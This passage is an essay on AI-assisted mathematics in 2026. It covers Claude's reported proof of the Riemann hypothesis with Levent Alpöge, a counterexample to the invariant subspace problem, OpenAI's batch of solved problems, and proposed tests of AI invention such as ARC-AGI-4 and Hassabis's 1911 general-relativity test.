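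*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's account of the discovery. Alpöge had been working with Claude to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem. They tried replacing repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, each imitating one repetition of a zero. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

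*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* explains that the chains, together with other advanced tools from number theory, give an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes that grows only slightly faster than √x. Nearly all the difficulty is in obtaining this limit, because fairly standard analysis then shows that the limit could not hold if the hypothesis were false.

The people involved contributed a great deal. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since student days, and chose both it and much of the strategy. The timeline in Mowshowitz's post begins on 6 October with a related argument that OpenAI had announced, and ends with the full proof on 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single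 prompt. The proof is therefore good evidence that Claude can take unexpected steps in a research programme, but weaker evidence that it could have carried out the programme alone.

### A new kind of mathematics?

Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This sounds like combining existing mathematics on a very large scale.

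In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this by dividing mathematics into 35 fields and sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into them, two found with AI and three by people. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of its links between steps joined different fields, both the highest figures among the five. Zador, who is not a mathematician, acknowledges that these figures are rough, because a program assigned each file to a field using only its name and the names of the results inside.

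Zador compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching more possible moves than any person could. The comparison is apt in that a model trained on every field can look for connections in more places than a specialist can. But an exhaustive search of possible proofs would never finish, because their number grows too fast. So Claude must have had some way of judging which steps were promising, and judging well in a situation that nobody had been in before is a form of generalisation.

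According to Zador, the leading mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, but it may have made such a connection. The solution certainly came earlier than expected. In October Tao thought that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, and Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in about 2035.

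Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to rule out that it contains a new concept. There is no readable paper, and Alpöge says written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the case Riemann proposed, written with help from several AI models, reduces the central inequality to thirteen statements that the Lean code proves but the guide doesn't. That code could contain a useful new idea under a name that means nothing to a human reader.

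### An operator in five pages

Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem in December 2026 is very different. Antipov (2026) is titled *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research").

The problem is about linear operators, rules that send each point of a space to a point in that space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves anything out of it. When a globe turns, for example, its axis is invariant because each point on the axis stays there. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. The usual proof finds a root of a certain polynomial, and there is no such polynomial in infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the result holds in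 a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, for operators that can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor. Claude showed that it doesn't by constructing a counterexample.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the computer proof and ran it through three independent checking programs. It also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. A counterexample in Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles, would not have been new, because Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces in some of them decades earlier. The new operator consists of many small shifting blocks stacked together, and shifts are among the most familiar operators in the subject.

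Claude therefore had familiar components and knew that people had reached a similar goal in a different kind of space. Their methods had not settled the Hilbert case, so Claude's arrangement of the components was new and far from obvious. This looks more like exploring than transforming, though specialists have had only a few days to study it. People contributed much less than they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Go Check Yourself credits the argument to an internal Claude model and says Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

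### Hundreds of results

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, to check whether AI's famous successes are limited to a few unusually suitable problems. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance.

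djbinder also looked at what share of the results were counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a general claim with a single case, so one might suspect that AI systems find them by trying many possibilities and keeping whatever works. The unit distance and invariant subspace results are both of this type. But among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

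OpenAI's release in October 2026 had almost the same share of counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 among 372 problems, or 21%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Any success on a problem that defeated specialists is informative, but the low success rate means that the model cannot be relied on to solve a particular problem.

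Mathematicians who recognised their own methods in the solutions give some of the best evidence about what was new. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a different kind of object, borrowed from the study of how moving systems behave in the long run. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

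A system that can combine methods well should be able to do this. Small language models often failed to use a familiar part in a position where they had not seen it during training, but OpenAI's model applied a specialised method to problems that its inventor had not connected with it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes clever new ideas in all 372 papers and expects mathematicians to find further uses for these ideas once they understand them. This prediction offers a practical test of whether a solution contains a new concept, because a concept that matters should help people with problems other than the one it came from.

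### Asking the question

Critics can accept all of this and still object that solving a stated problem is different from inventing the problem or the concepts needed to state it. Riemann asked his question in 1859 and Erdős asked his in 1946. A mathematician who chooses a problem has already decided what is worth knowing, and a precise statement of it gives a machine a criterion for success.

People sometimes supply the main strategy too. In September 2026, OpenAI and a team including Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced AI-assisted results on the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose approach differed radically from that of most mathematicians. In this case, people took the step that came closest to transforming the field.

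Tao (2026) had warned shortly before that an AI solution could spoil the fluid problem as a source of further advances. A solution has little direct use in physics because engineers already simulate fluids well, so much of the problem's value lies in the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested to Alpöge another problem that AI solved, made a related complaint in Fortune (2026). He said that anyone could check that the answer was correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

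These complaints are about how much people learn from a proof, and don't show that the machine lacked ideas. Solving a stated problem can also require inventing new concepts. Évariste Galois developed the theory of groups in the 1830s to answer an existing question about which equations have solutions of a certain form. So a machine's answer to a question that people posed may contain a new concept, and we have to examine the proof to find out.

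There is also some evidence that AI systems can change the question they are given. In August 2026, Anthropic described how a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Claude failed, but made progress on the related problem of how many of the zeros can be proved to lie on it. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. In *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said this showed Claude could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

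It is a modest example, because 41.6% was already a well-known record to improve on. Claude (2026) credits the model with the argument and its verification, but notes that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Recognising that a failed attempt has produced something else of value is part of research, but it is still some way short of opening up a new subject.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Unlike chess, mathematics has no fixed goal, because mathematicians keep adding new definitions and questions. A system could prove every theorem people gave it without contributing any of these.

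### Inventing general relativity

Two proposed tests aim to measure this remaining ability. One is ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize is planning around what it calls the invention gap. It is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to discover rules that a designer has already chosen.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. We know the answer, and the training data cannot contain it if the developers keep out all later text. The system would also have to produce a new physical theory, not just prove a statement it was given.

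The choice of date matters considerably. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. He had also predicted that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. The mathematics of curved space was decades old, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. A system with this material would still need to work out that gravity could be the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations.

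This history also makes it harder to dismiss the mathematical results as mere combination. General relativity is a standard example of a transformative idea, yet Einstein combined his own physical principle with a geometry that other people had developed. Boden's kinds of creativity overlap, and a sufficiently unexpected combination can change the rules of a subject.

Attempts to build a suitable system are at an early stage. The Ranke-4B language models, made for historical research, have four billion weights, and one version was trained only on text up to 1913. The models were trained on about 80 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of Llama 3's total. If such a model failed to derive general relativity, the cause might be its size and the shortage of old text rather than an inability of language models to invent. A success would also need careful checking, because the idea could be revealed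 by a modern footnote in a reprinted book or by leading questions from someone who knows the answer.

### Who would pass?

Almost no human would pass Hassabis's test. Thousands of physicists had access to the same knowledge as Einstein in 1911, but only he built general relativity from it, although the mathematician David Hilbert reached similar equations at about the same time after hearing him lecture. If ordinary people have general intelligence, it can't require something that nearly all of them would fail to do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the same point when they chose not to require revolutionary discoveries. The point also applies to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician had done.

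Defenders of the tests can reply that success would be informative even if failure would not. They can also point out that ordinary people invent things on a smaller scale all the time, without anyone first giving them a precise statement of the problem. Children make up games and change the rules when a game turns out to be unfair, and colleagues coin a word for a situation that keeps arising at work.

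Chollet's criterion calls for tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, so ARC-AGI-4 would have to use inventions of about this size. It would also need a new way of scoring, because a grid puzzle has one correct output, whereas the designers can't list in advance every good idea a player might have. They could score an invention by its effects, such as how much a tool or rule the player made up shortens the solutions to later problems.
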